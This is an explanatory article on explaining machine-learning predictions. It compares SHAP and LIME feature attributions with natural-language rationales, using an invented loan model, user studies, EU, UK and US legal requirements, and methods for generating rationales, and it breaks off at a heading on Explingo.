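# Natural-language rationales for machine-learning predictions, and whether they help users more than feature attributions

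## What feature attributions and rationales are

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one. Lenders use these models to score credit, and doctors use them in diagnosis. The estimate is the model's *prediction*, and each item of input, such as an income or a blood value, is a *feature*. Many models combine features in ways nobody could follow by reading the program, so researchers have developed methods to explain single predictions, as part of a field called explainable AI.

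A *feature attribution* is a common kind of explanation that gives each feature a score for how much it moved one prediction up or down. A *rationale* explains the prediction by giving a reason in ordinary language for a particular kind of reader. That reader is usually an *end user*, a person who acts on the prediction or is affected by it, and who did not build the model.

An invented loan model uses two features: missed payments on earlier debts and time in the current job. Real credit models use dozens, but two keep the arithmetic simple. For an applicant who has missed payments and started the current job recently, the model predicts a 55% chance of default, or failure to repay. The loan officer and the applicant are both end users.

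### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

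Suppose the loan model predicts 0.20 given neither feature, 0.40 given only the missed payments, 0.25 given only the short job, and 0.55 given both. The 0.20 is the *base value*, the model's average prediction. SHAP has to divide the 0.35 increase from 0.20 to 0.55 between the two features, which is difficult because each feature's contribution depends on which is added first.

| Order | Missed payments add | Short job adds |
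|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 |
| Short job first | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.10 |

SHAP takes the average over all orders. The result for each feature is its *SHAP value*: 0.25 for the missed payments and 0.10 for the short job. In symbols, for a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

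The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those features. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly that group comes before i. With two features there are two orders, so each fraction is ½, and the attribution for missed payments is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.25, as in the table.

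The two values add up to 0.35, the whole gap. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get a score of zero, and that a feature's score not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements. The formula is slow to compute because the number of groups doubles with every added feature, so for large models the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

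A list with one score per feature can't show how the features interact. The short job adds 0.05 on its own but 0.15 on top of missed payments. Each feature increases the other's effect, and a loan officer might well want to know that.

### What "unknown" means

Most models cannot run with a blank in the form. When SHAP software treats a feature as unknown, it fills the blank with values from other people and averages the results. To see this in the loan case, suppose that one applicant in five has missed payments, that half have held their job only a short time, and that neither fact is any guide to the other. The model's full set of predictions is:

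| | Long time in job | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 | 0.55 |

If the model is given only the missed payments, the job history is filled in as short half the time and long half the time, and the outputs of 0.55 and 0.25 average to 0.40. The figures of 0.25 and 0.20 are calculated the same way. So the scores depend on the people whose data fills in the missing values, as well as on the applicant and the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats this background data as part of what a SHAP value measures, which seems right, since different background data gives different correct SHAP values.

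When features are correlated, their scores can depend on how the software fills in the blanks, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants have recently moved house. The model ignores this, but in the bank's data the people who are new in their jobs are exactly the people who have just moved. If the software fills each blank without regard to the known features, the house move scores zero and the other scores stay the same. If it uses only combinations that occur in the data, learning about the move also reveals whether the applicant is new in their job. The two features then share the credit at about 0.04 each, and the score for missed payments rises to 0.27.

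Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that two versions of SHAP can give different attributions for the same prediction. Their toy model for hiring movers recommends every man and no woman. For a man who is a good lifter, SHAP in its original definition gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well, because all the good lifters in their data are men. KernelSHAP, a common variant, treats the features as independent and gives 0.10 to being male and zero to lifting well. Anyone who wrote a rationale from the even split would describe a discriminatory model as one that gives equal weight to sex and strength.

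Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether the even split is a mistake depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a default model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced them one by one with the average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations, which they call true to the model. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that respects correlations, which they call true to the data, found more of the 40. A biologist wants to learn about the genes, whereas a rejected loan applicant has reason to care about the particular model that rejected them. The version true to the model therefore looks like the better standard choice for explaining a prediction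 to an end user. Its drawback is that it fills in one feature without regard to the others, which can test the model on people who could not exist, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with body weight and body-mass index.

The baseline also matters, even when no features are correlated. An applicant might ask to be compared with somebody who has a clean record and a long-held job, whose prediction is 0.125, instead of with the average over everyone. Under the same formula, the missed payments still get 0.25, but the short job rises from 0.10 to 0.175. Merrick and Taly found a similar shift in a LendingClub model for a rejected applicant with a score of 0.28. Against all applicants, recently opened accounts got 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. Against accepted applicants only, those three rose to 0.02, 0.02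 and 0.03. The changes are small, but they determine whether an explanation mentions the applicant's credit score.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that zero, the mean and the median can each lead to different attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They do not consider it a defect that scores vary with the baseline, so long as researchers state which baseline they used and do not present the result as the only possible one. This is a reasonable standard for researchers, but end users seldom hear which baseline was used and would have little idea what to do with the information.

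### LIME and heat maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, SHAP's main older rival. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that gives roughly the same answers. Copies close to the original count for more. The simple model's weights are the features' scores. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

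Their most persuasive example is a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of new posts. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Attributions are good for this kind of model checking, though in this case the task was for someone with access to the model and the skill to repair it.

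Single pixels mean too little to a viewer, so LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys some of them out, and scores each patch. Other methods compute the scores from the internals of an image-recognition network. A heat map shows the picture with its influential regions in brighter colours. It is the visual equivalent of the two loan scores and has the same kind of limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that prediction, because the colour covers the whole picture.

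Unlike SHAP values, LIME scores need not add up to the prediction, and the two methods may rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. A sentence written from such scores, such as "the main reason was the missed payments", may therefore be true under one method and false under another.

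### What the scores leave out

Even if everyone agrees on the method and the baseline, a loan officer cannot learn from scores of 0.25 and 0.10 why missed payments should matter. The officer can easily supply a reason, but only from their own knowledge of borrowers. The scores would look the same if the feature were the applicant's shoe size.

The scores describe a model that has learned correlations, so they also do not establish that missed payments cause default. Sarpong and Commey collect misreadings from published applied work, including the claims that a feature "caused" a prediction and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. No standard attribution method supports either claim without strong extra assumptions.

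The loan case shows how far off the second reading can be. If the applicant had held the job for longer, the prediction would fall from 0.55 to 0.25. That is a drop of 0.30, three times the feature's score. Without the missed payments it would fall to 0.175, a drop of 0.375 where the score is 0.25. So an applicant who wants to know what to change cannot get the answer from the scores. They do not even distinguish what an applicant can change from what is past changing: time in a job accumulates by itself, while a missed payment stays missed. (The LendingClub experiment of Chen and colleagues has this weakness too. It set features to their averages, and one of the features was age.)

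The base value is a poor guide to what is normal. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), SHAP values explain why the model gave this prediction rather than its average prediction, and there may be no actual case that gets the average. In the invented bank, the average is 0.20, but every applicant gets 0.125, 0.175, 0.25 or 0.55.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) distinguishes two aims of an explanation: describing how the model reached its decision and being understandable to the user. It credits SHAP with partly achieving only the first. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, some participating experts found SHAP charts confusing, and one suggested plain text for ordinary consumers.

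### A rationale for the same loan

Plain text for the loan case might look like this. The words in italics have no counterpart in the scores.

> The model puts this applicant's chance of default at 55%, against an average of 20%. The missed payments account for most of the difference. *They suggest that money is already tight.* The short time in the current job adds a smaller amount, *because new employees are more likely to be laid off. A risk of 20% is normal for this kind of loan, and a year of payments on time would help a second application.*

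The words in ordinary type restate the prediction, the base value and the two SHAP values ("most" stands for 0.25 out of 0.35). The words in italics add what the scores leave out, and each of them could be wrong. The model has no feature for tight money. New employees may lose their jobs more often, but the model could equally have picked up the pattern because people who change jobs a lot tend to be young. The word "normal" presents an average as if it were a standard.

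The advice is the riskiest addition, because someone may act on it. The model's only input about payment history is whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, so a year of paying on time would not change its prediction. Staying in the job longer would lower the prediction to 0.25, but a writer who had only the two scores could not know that.

Still, the additions are the reason to write a rationale. Without them, the text only states two scores in a sentence, and it could only improve on how the chart presents those scores.

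A text like this one, which starts from attribution scores, is a *narrated attribution*. The writer may be a person, a template with blanks, or a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares such texts with *self-generated rationales*, in which the language model that makes the prediction also writes the reason for it. In the loan case, the bank would give the whole application to a language model and get back "55%" with a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph might be identical to the one above, but there would be no scores to check it against, and so no quick way to tell the restated parts from the added ones.

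The idea of a rationale as something that suits a non-expert's situation owes much to *Automated Rationale Generation*, by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019). They recorded people talking through their moves in the arcade game *Frogger* and trained a network on the recordings to produce similar remarks for a program that played the game. For a move to the right, the network produced "I had cars to the left and in front of me". Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as an explanation that justifies an action by how a human would think, and they say it need not reveal how the program really decided. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Rationalization* (2017), called this "rationalization" and reserved "explanation" for an accurate account of how the program decided. Ehsan and colleagues dropped the older word partly because it suggests making excuses.

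Many people who write rationales for loan or medical predictions want them to be accurate, but the term also covers texts written with other aims. A text can therefore be called a rationale even if it doesn't describe the model accurately.

Research on language processing has an older and quite different use of the term "rationale". In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to pick out short, coherent pieces of the input text, called the rationale, that were enough by themselves to produce the same prediction as the full text. If the loan application included a letter, a rationale in this sense would be a few words of that letter, perhaps "missed two payments" and "started in March", with no sentence to connect them. This kind of rationale has more in common with a feature attribution than with the paragraph above.

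Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations by people and call the extracted kind "highlights" and the written kind "free-text". In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether a dog running on a race track contradicts the statement that it is running around its yard. A highlight can only mark words in those two descriptions, while the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", gives a fact found in neither. "Rationale" is still used for extracted text, for instance in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), so a paper with the word in its title may contain no written reasons.

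### Terms for judging an explanation

A well-written text can still be useless. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes properties of the text, such as coherence, from its measurable effect on what a reader then does. Four recurring terms each describe one or the other.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the prediction, so a text that attributed the loan prediction mainly to the short job would be unfaithful. *Plausibility* is how right an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The remark about layoffs would convince many loan officers even if the model did not use job history.

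Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. They also hold that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and must sometimes be wrong, so they propose asking how faithful an explanation is and for which cases.

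*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for an unaltered input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use the term counterfactual simulation for predicting the output for an altered version of a case the reader has already seen explained, such as the same applicant after ten years in the job. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the measure as shifting attention from inner workings to usefulness.

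The loan scores show that a correct attribution can do badly on this measure. An officer who knows that the short job contributed 0.10 will probably subtract it from 0.55 and expect 0.45 for the applicant with ten years in the job, but the model gives 0.25. The SHAP values mislead the officer even though they are correct by their own definition. A rationale that mentioned how the two features worsen each other's effect would have helped the officer more, provided that its writer had looked beyond the scores.

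*Reliance* is how often a person follows the model's prediction. For example, a loan officer relies on the model if she turns down every applicant it rates as likely to default. Reliance differs from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. An officer may distrust the model but follow it anyway because the bank's rules make disagreeing awkward.

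Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) measures these separately. The first measure covers cases where the person starts out wrong and switches to the model's correct advice, as when the officer was about to approve a loan that would have failed and the prediction of 55% changes the decision. The second covers cases where the model is wrong and the person keeps their own correct judgement. A rationale that makes the officer follow the model more often, whether the model is right or wrong, will improve the first measure and worsen the second.

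## What makes a reason suit the reader's situation

The additions to the loan rationale were guesses at what its readers would want to know. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most builders of explainable AI relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen, pick out one or two causes, prefer causes to statistics, and fit the explanation to what the listener knows and believes.

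Most of the evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to each other, such as a fight at school. It is a good source of ideas for explaining predictions, but it can't show that those ideas work for that purpose.

### Why this outcome rather than another

According to Miller, someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?" He calls P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, and a good answer has to cite a difference between the two. For example, "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either.

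The rejected loan applicant could have any of several foils, or comparison cases, in mind. One might be a friend who got the loan despite also missing payments, but who has held the same job for years. The model gives the friend 25% and the applicant 55%, and they differ only in job history, so the applicant's short time in the job accounts for the whole difference. If the friend instead had a clean record and a new job, the friend's prediction would be 17.5%, and the missed payments would account for the whole difference. The rationale drafted earlier gave the missed payments as the main reason. That is correct when the applicant is compared with the average of 20%, but it is the wrong answer for an applicant who is thinking of the first friend.

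SHAP values have a foil, the average prediction, but the software chooses it, and few readers would choose it themselves. Miller suggests asking readers for their foil or, failing that, assuming they mean the normal case. A patient diagnosed with glaucoma could be compared with typical people who don't have it. For a loan, the obvious default is a typical approved applicant, much as in Merrick and Taly's second comparison.

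Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users’ views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, tested whether readers value an explanation that addresses the outcome they probably expected. A decision tree reaches its prediction by asking a series of questions about the features, and the basic explanation listed the answers. The longer version began with an expectation that the data would support, then explained why it did not hold in this case. In one example, a child with good current childcare got a priority place at a nursery. In the data, 54% of such children go on the waiting list and 11% get priority, so a reader might well expect the waiting list. The explanation gave these figures, then added that among children in average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

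About half of the study's 83 valid participants worked on nursery admissions, and the rest on whether telephone customers would leave their provider. They guessed each outcome, saw the prediction, and rated both explanations side by side on five-point scales. In the nursery cases, the longer texts scored 3.61 against 3.02 for understanding the AI's reasoning, and 3.56 against 3.23 for willingness to act on the prediction. In the telephone cases, only the rating for completeness clearly improved, from 2.93 to 3.22. The longer texts helped most when the prediction differed from the participant's guess. In the nursery cases, their advantage in rated understanding was 0.95 points when the two differed and 0.41 when they matched. Participants who had guessed right also found more irrelevant or misleading material in the longer texts.

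All these measures are self-reports, so they show only that people felt they understood more. The longer texts also averaged 60 words, compared with 29 for the basic ones, and people may simply like longer explanations. But length alone can't explain the results, because one kind of longer text did no better than the basic one. This kind told readers that a feature had surprisingly made no difference when the outcome itself was no surprise, and in the telephone cases they preferred the basic version by 20 to 14. Maruf and colleagues also showed participants the relevant percentages before the guess, which may have created the expectation that the text then addressed. Still, everything in the longer texts came from the data or the tree, so the writers could adapt to the reader without making anything up.

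In a second study, 89 people imagined themselves as patients whose risk of heart disease had been predicted by a decision tree. Their goal was to understand the prediction, change it or keep it, and they chose from six follow-up questions. "Which factor changes will result in a specific different prediction for me?" ranked first when the goal was to understand or change the prediction, and second when it was to keep it. Each goal came with a different patient, which may explain some of the differences between goals.

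### Which causes to mention

When a credit model uses dozens of features, an explanation of its decision should leave most of them out. Miller reports that people tend to select the abnormal cause. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they cite the faulty seals and ignore the oxygen in the air, which was just as necessary but is present at every launch. In the invented bank, missed payments are rarer than short jobs, so they are the natural cause to mention.

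Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied. Those who knew only that he studied 31 hours a week predicted better grades than those who had also read irrelevant facts about him. When he studied 3 hours, the irrelevant facts raised the predictions. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random from the person's history. Readers apparently assume that whatever an explainer mentions matters. A rationale that mentioned the applicant's house move, which the model ignores, might therefore make the missed payments look less serious.

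There is also evidence against leaving too much out. Kulesza and colleagues, whose work Miller also covers, gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. People understood the system most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort. They least liked correct but incomplete explanations, and asked for more clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to make explanations correct and complete without overwhelming the user, and Miller points out that the last aim conflicts with the other two. The right balance probably depends on how often someone uses the model. A loan officer who sees its predictions every day has reason to learn how it works in general, while an applicant may see only one prediction.

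### The reason behind a pattern

Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% would not satisfy her, because she wants to know the cause. An applicant who hears that people with missed payments default more often is in much the same position. The remark that missed payments "suggest that money is already tight" was an attempt to supply the cause.

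Readers need such a reason most when the pattern looks backwards. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple models to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The word "problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied buyers write things like "no more problems", while "fit" predicted a negative one because buyers seldom mention fit unless the product fits badly. A feature attribution would show both patterns correctly but leave the reader baffled because it wouldn't explain them. Readers may also invent their own explanations. Qu and colleagues cite a study in which participants made up reasons why randomly highlighted words were predictive.

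In their own experiment, 300 people each saw four puzzling words on one of six versions of the screen, with 50 people per version. One group saw only the word. The others also saw a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, a set of example reviews, a list of common phrases containing the word, or the chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

Some of the measures were tasks in which participants had to say which sentiment the word predicted, judge whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence (it always should), and list situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. With no help, they got the sentiment right half the time, which is chance, and both judgements right only a quarter of the time. The chart alone improved both judgements, though it displayed the answer to the first. But people who had only the chart struggled to think of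 valid situations, and their self-reported understanding and trust were no better than with no help. The chart combined with reviews or phrases gave the best results overall, improving both judgements and self-reported understanding, helpfulness and trust. Confidence did not rise in any group.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating that people benefit from knowing the reason behind a pattern. But participants worked out the reason themselves from phrases and reviews in the training data, and a written sentence stating it might work better or worse.

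Qu and colleagues also found a way to tell which features need a reason. They used BART, an early language model, to estimate which words would seem positive or negative to people, and its estimates correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91. A program could use such estimates to explain only the odd features and avoid annoying readers by explaining obvious ones.

### What the reader already knows

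Miller treats an explanation as part of a conversation, in which people try to say what is true and relevant and no more than the listener needs. He describes an experiment in which participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school. Some believed their listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. They chose causes they thought the listener didn't already know.

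The loan officer and the applicant differ in just this way. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, classify readers by their knowledge and their goals. Bankers know a lot about lending and little about the technology, and they want help with a decision. Customers know little about either, and want to understand or contest what happened to them. So the officer can do without a lecture on layoffs but has no way to guess that the model treats the two features as much worse in combination. The applicant knows about the missed payments, but may not know that the bank does, or that a new job counts against her. Two versions might read:

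> *For the officer:* The model estimates the risk at 55%. With the missed payments but more time in the job, it would be 25%. With the new job but no missed payments, it would be 17.5%.

> *For the applicant:* The model rated you as high risk because you have missed payments and have been in your job only a short time. If you had been in your job longer, it would have estimated your risk at 25% instead of 55%.

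Both versions are true of the model. Their writer had to run the model on altered applications, but didn't need to know why borrowers default.

Fitting a reason to what the reader *believes* is more dangerous. People accept an explanation more readily if it agrees with their beliefs and if one cause covers several facts. In one experiment Miller reviews, people explaining why a woman has gained weight and feels tired and sick prefer pregnancy to three separate causes. Lombrozo found that many people still chose the single cause when given figures showing that the separate causes were jointly more likely, although the preference weakened. A writer could blame "financial trouble" for both the missed payments and the change of job, and most readers would probably accept this explanation, even though the model has no such feature.

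Miller suggests that an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. But for a loan officer deciding whether to believe the model, Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against convincing but false explanations seems clearly right.

### Reporting the model and justifying the outcome

Miller adopts a definition of *justification* as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to Swartout, who in 1983 separated explaining what a program did from justifying it. Swartout argued that a justification needs the knowledge that went into writing the program, so his system XPLAIN kept a record of the program's development. A model that learned from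 data has no such record. The loan model was built without anyone specifying why missed payments matter, so anyone who justifies its prediction has to get the reason from somewhere else.

Meske and colleagues want explanations to offer more justification, because they think end users mostly need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the AI decide?" In their example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of a patient's blood-pressure drug. The SHAP values are +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood-pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. They prefer a narrative that justifies the lower dose by citing the consistently good readings and some decline in the kidney tests.

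This narrative is much easier to follow than the scores, and a nurse could act on it, but it misrepresents the scores. It omits age, the second-largest influence. It also gives the blood-pressure readings as the first reason for the lower dose, although on the usual reading of the signs they counted against it. The example may have been meant only to show a difference in style, but it also shows how naturally a writer who wants a recommendation to make sense will drop or reverse whatever doesn't fit.

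Miller's findings help to explain this tendency. A writer can find the right contrast and choose among the causes by running the model and looking at its data. But to explain what causes the pattern, or to link it to the reader's beliefs, the writer usually needs knowledge of borrowers or patients. As the writer adds more of this knowledge, the text becomes more of an argument that the prediction is right. Such an argument can be useful because it gives an expert something to check, as long as the reader doesn't mistake it for a report of how the model made the prediction.

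An explanation that only reports how a model made its prediction can be unsuitable for its reader. In the heart-disease study, Maruf and colleagues' program produced a text for a high-risk patient saying that starting to smoke would not change his prediction. This was true because the decision tree did not use smoking for patients with his other features, but a doctor would not want a patient to read it without comment.

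Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, ran an experiment that shows how easily people can mistake a justification for a report. They asked 759 people in the United States which films they had seen and then recommended others. One group got no explanation, another got a generic explanation by the language model GPT-4 Turbo, and a third got one that linked the new film to films the participant had seen, for instance *Ready Player One* to *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

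| | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scope for feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Practical usefulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Fluent prose alone evidently did little, since the generic text was no better than no explanation on any of the four outcomes, and people were less willing to watch the film after reading it. The contextualised text beat no explanation on all four. When Feng and colleagues accounted for each person giving several ratings, the contextualised text had a clear advantage only in the first and last rows, and the harm from the generic text was no longer statistically significant. A smaller repeat with 140 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the main findings. All the outcomes are self-reported, including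 willingness to watch, and nobody checked whether participants watched the films.

The first row includes agreement with the statement that the text "helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on". But the prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo only the film, the viewing history and an instruction to highlight how the film fit that history, with no information about how the system had picked the film. The text that participants rated highest for transparency and trust was therefore a personalised sales pitch. This hardly matters for films, but the same instruction applied to loans would produce a reason why the refusal suited the applicant's circumstances, regardless of how the model had reached its decision.

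### What the law asks for

Courts and regulators that demand reasons mostly want a report of how the decision was made. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, covers the court's 27 February judgment in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet then failed to give the customer the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data-protection law requires.

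The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, as the applicant's version of the loan rationale above does. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access. The Court left the dispute to the Austrian court, but its reading of the law binds courts across the EU that face a similar question.

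Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a "rationale explanation" in *What goes into an explanation?* as the reasons that led to a decision, in an accessible and non-technical form. This is stricter than Ehsan and colleagues' use of "rationale", which did not require the text to reveal how the program decided. The ICO's definition is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020 guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and the Act's data-protection provisions are now in force.

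In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must be the factors the scoring system actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the invented loan, the lender could probably write "missed payments; length of employment", which is a feature attribution without the numbers.

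## How rationales are written

A lender that refuses thousands of applications a month can't pay somebody to write each explanation, so software has to write most of them. Developers have tried three approaches: training a network on reasons people have given, turning attribution scores into prose, and asking the language model that made a prediction to explain it. The approaches differ most in what information about the prediction is available to the software writing the text, which limits how accurately the text can describe the model.

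### Learning from people's reasons

For their *Frogger* experiment, Ehsan and colleagues had to collect people's reasons from scratch. In the game, a player steers a frog past cars and across floating logs. Their version paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the spoken reason, and the player could correct the transcript. Sixty players gave reasons for more than 2,000 moves.

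The researchers used this collection to train an encoder-decoder, a kind of network common in machine translation. The encoder turns a sequence into numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into a new sequence, one word at a time. The input described the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, and the output was the remark.

One version of the network received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, and another received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the window version generated a rationale about the cars nearby, while the whole-board version generated "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react. Some rationales were garbled, including one about the need to make sure that "the laws are aligned", where "laws" is almost certainly a transcription error for "logs" that the network had learned.

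The input didn't record why the program made its move. Given the same board and move, the network would write the same remark whether the program had planned carefully or moved at random. In the evaluation, 128 participants rated remarks about five moves made by human players rather than by a program. They preferred the generated remarks to ones picked at random from the collection, but liked the best human remarks most.

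In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions. The whole-board remarks gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the window remarks. Many thought the whole-board remarks came from an agent that planned ahead, but both sets explained the same moves. The remarks differed only because the network that wrote them had received different input.

The approach fails when a program bases its decisions on different factors than a person would. The risk is small in *Frogger*, where any player would try to avoid the cars. But a credit model may have learned a pattern that no loan officer would think of, and a network trained on loan officers' remarks would still explain the model's predictions with the reasons loan officers give.

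*Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions* (Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, 2023) also used human-written examples, but these described charts of attribution scores. Eight computer scientists wrote a summary of each chart, covering ten types of model and 40 datasets. Only 469 of the 700 texts passed a check for correctness.

Burton and colleagues then trained two early language models, BART and T5, to produce such texts from a list of the scores. Before training, software replaced every feature name with a placeholder such as F4, and it restored the real names at the end. The placeholders helped the models apply what they had learned from one subject to another, but also prevented them from giving any reason that depended on the subject, such as why a particular feature makes a wine better. The result is therefore a narrated attribution, even though its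 style came from people.

In a check of 30 cases, between 25% and 42% of BART's sentences contained an error or made no sense, depending on the version. Sentences that named the top features were usually right. Sentences about groups such as "all the remaining features" were the least accurate, with between 49% and 91% wrong. Such a sentence is true only if it holds for every feature in the group, and these models could not reliably keep track of them all.

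### Turning scores into prose

The simplest way to narrate an attribution is a template. For the loan model, it might be:

> The model estimates a [prediction] chance of default. The average is [base value]. [Feature 1] [raises/lowers] the estimate by [score 1], and [feature 2] [raises/lowers] it by [score 2].

A short program fills in the blanks and chooses the verb from the sign of each score:

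> The model estimates a 55% chance of default, compared with an average of 20%. Missed payments raise the estimate by 25 percentage points, and a short time in the current job raises it by 10.

Once a developer has tested the program, it should report the scores correctly for every applicant. But every reader gets the same dull text, and with thirty features it becomes a list. Some of the dullness, though, comes from which blanks the template has. If the program also ran the model with a longer time in the job, it could fill another blank with the result, 25%, and the template would produce much of the applicant's version from the previous section.

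A language model with the same four numbers, and an instruction to write for a loan officer, might produce this instead:

> This application has a risk of 55%, well above the average of 20%. The biggest concern is the applicant's history of missed payments, which suggests difficulty keeping up with debts. A recent job change adds uncertainty because the applicant's income may not yet be stable.

This version reads better but omits both scores. "History" suggests repeated trouble, whereas the feature records only whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. "Change of job" assumes there was an earlier job. The opening claim is true at the invented bank, but an average of 20% wasn't enough to show it. The next applicant's text might contain different errors, so a developer can't confirm that all the texts are accurate by checking a few.

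### Explingo's writer and grader

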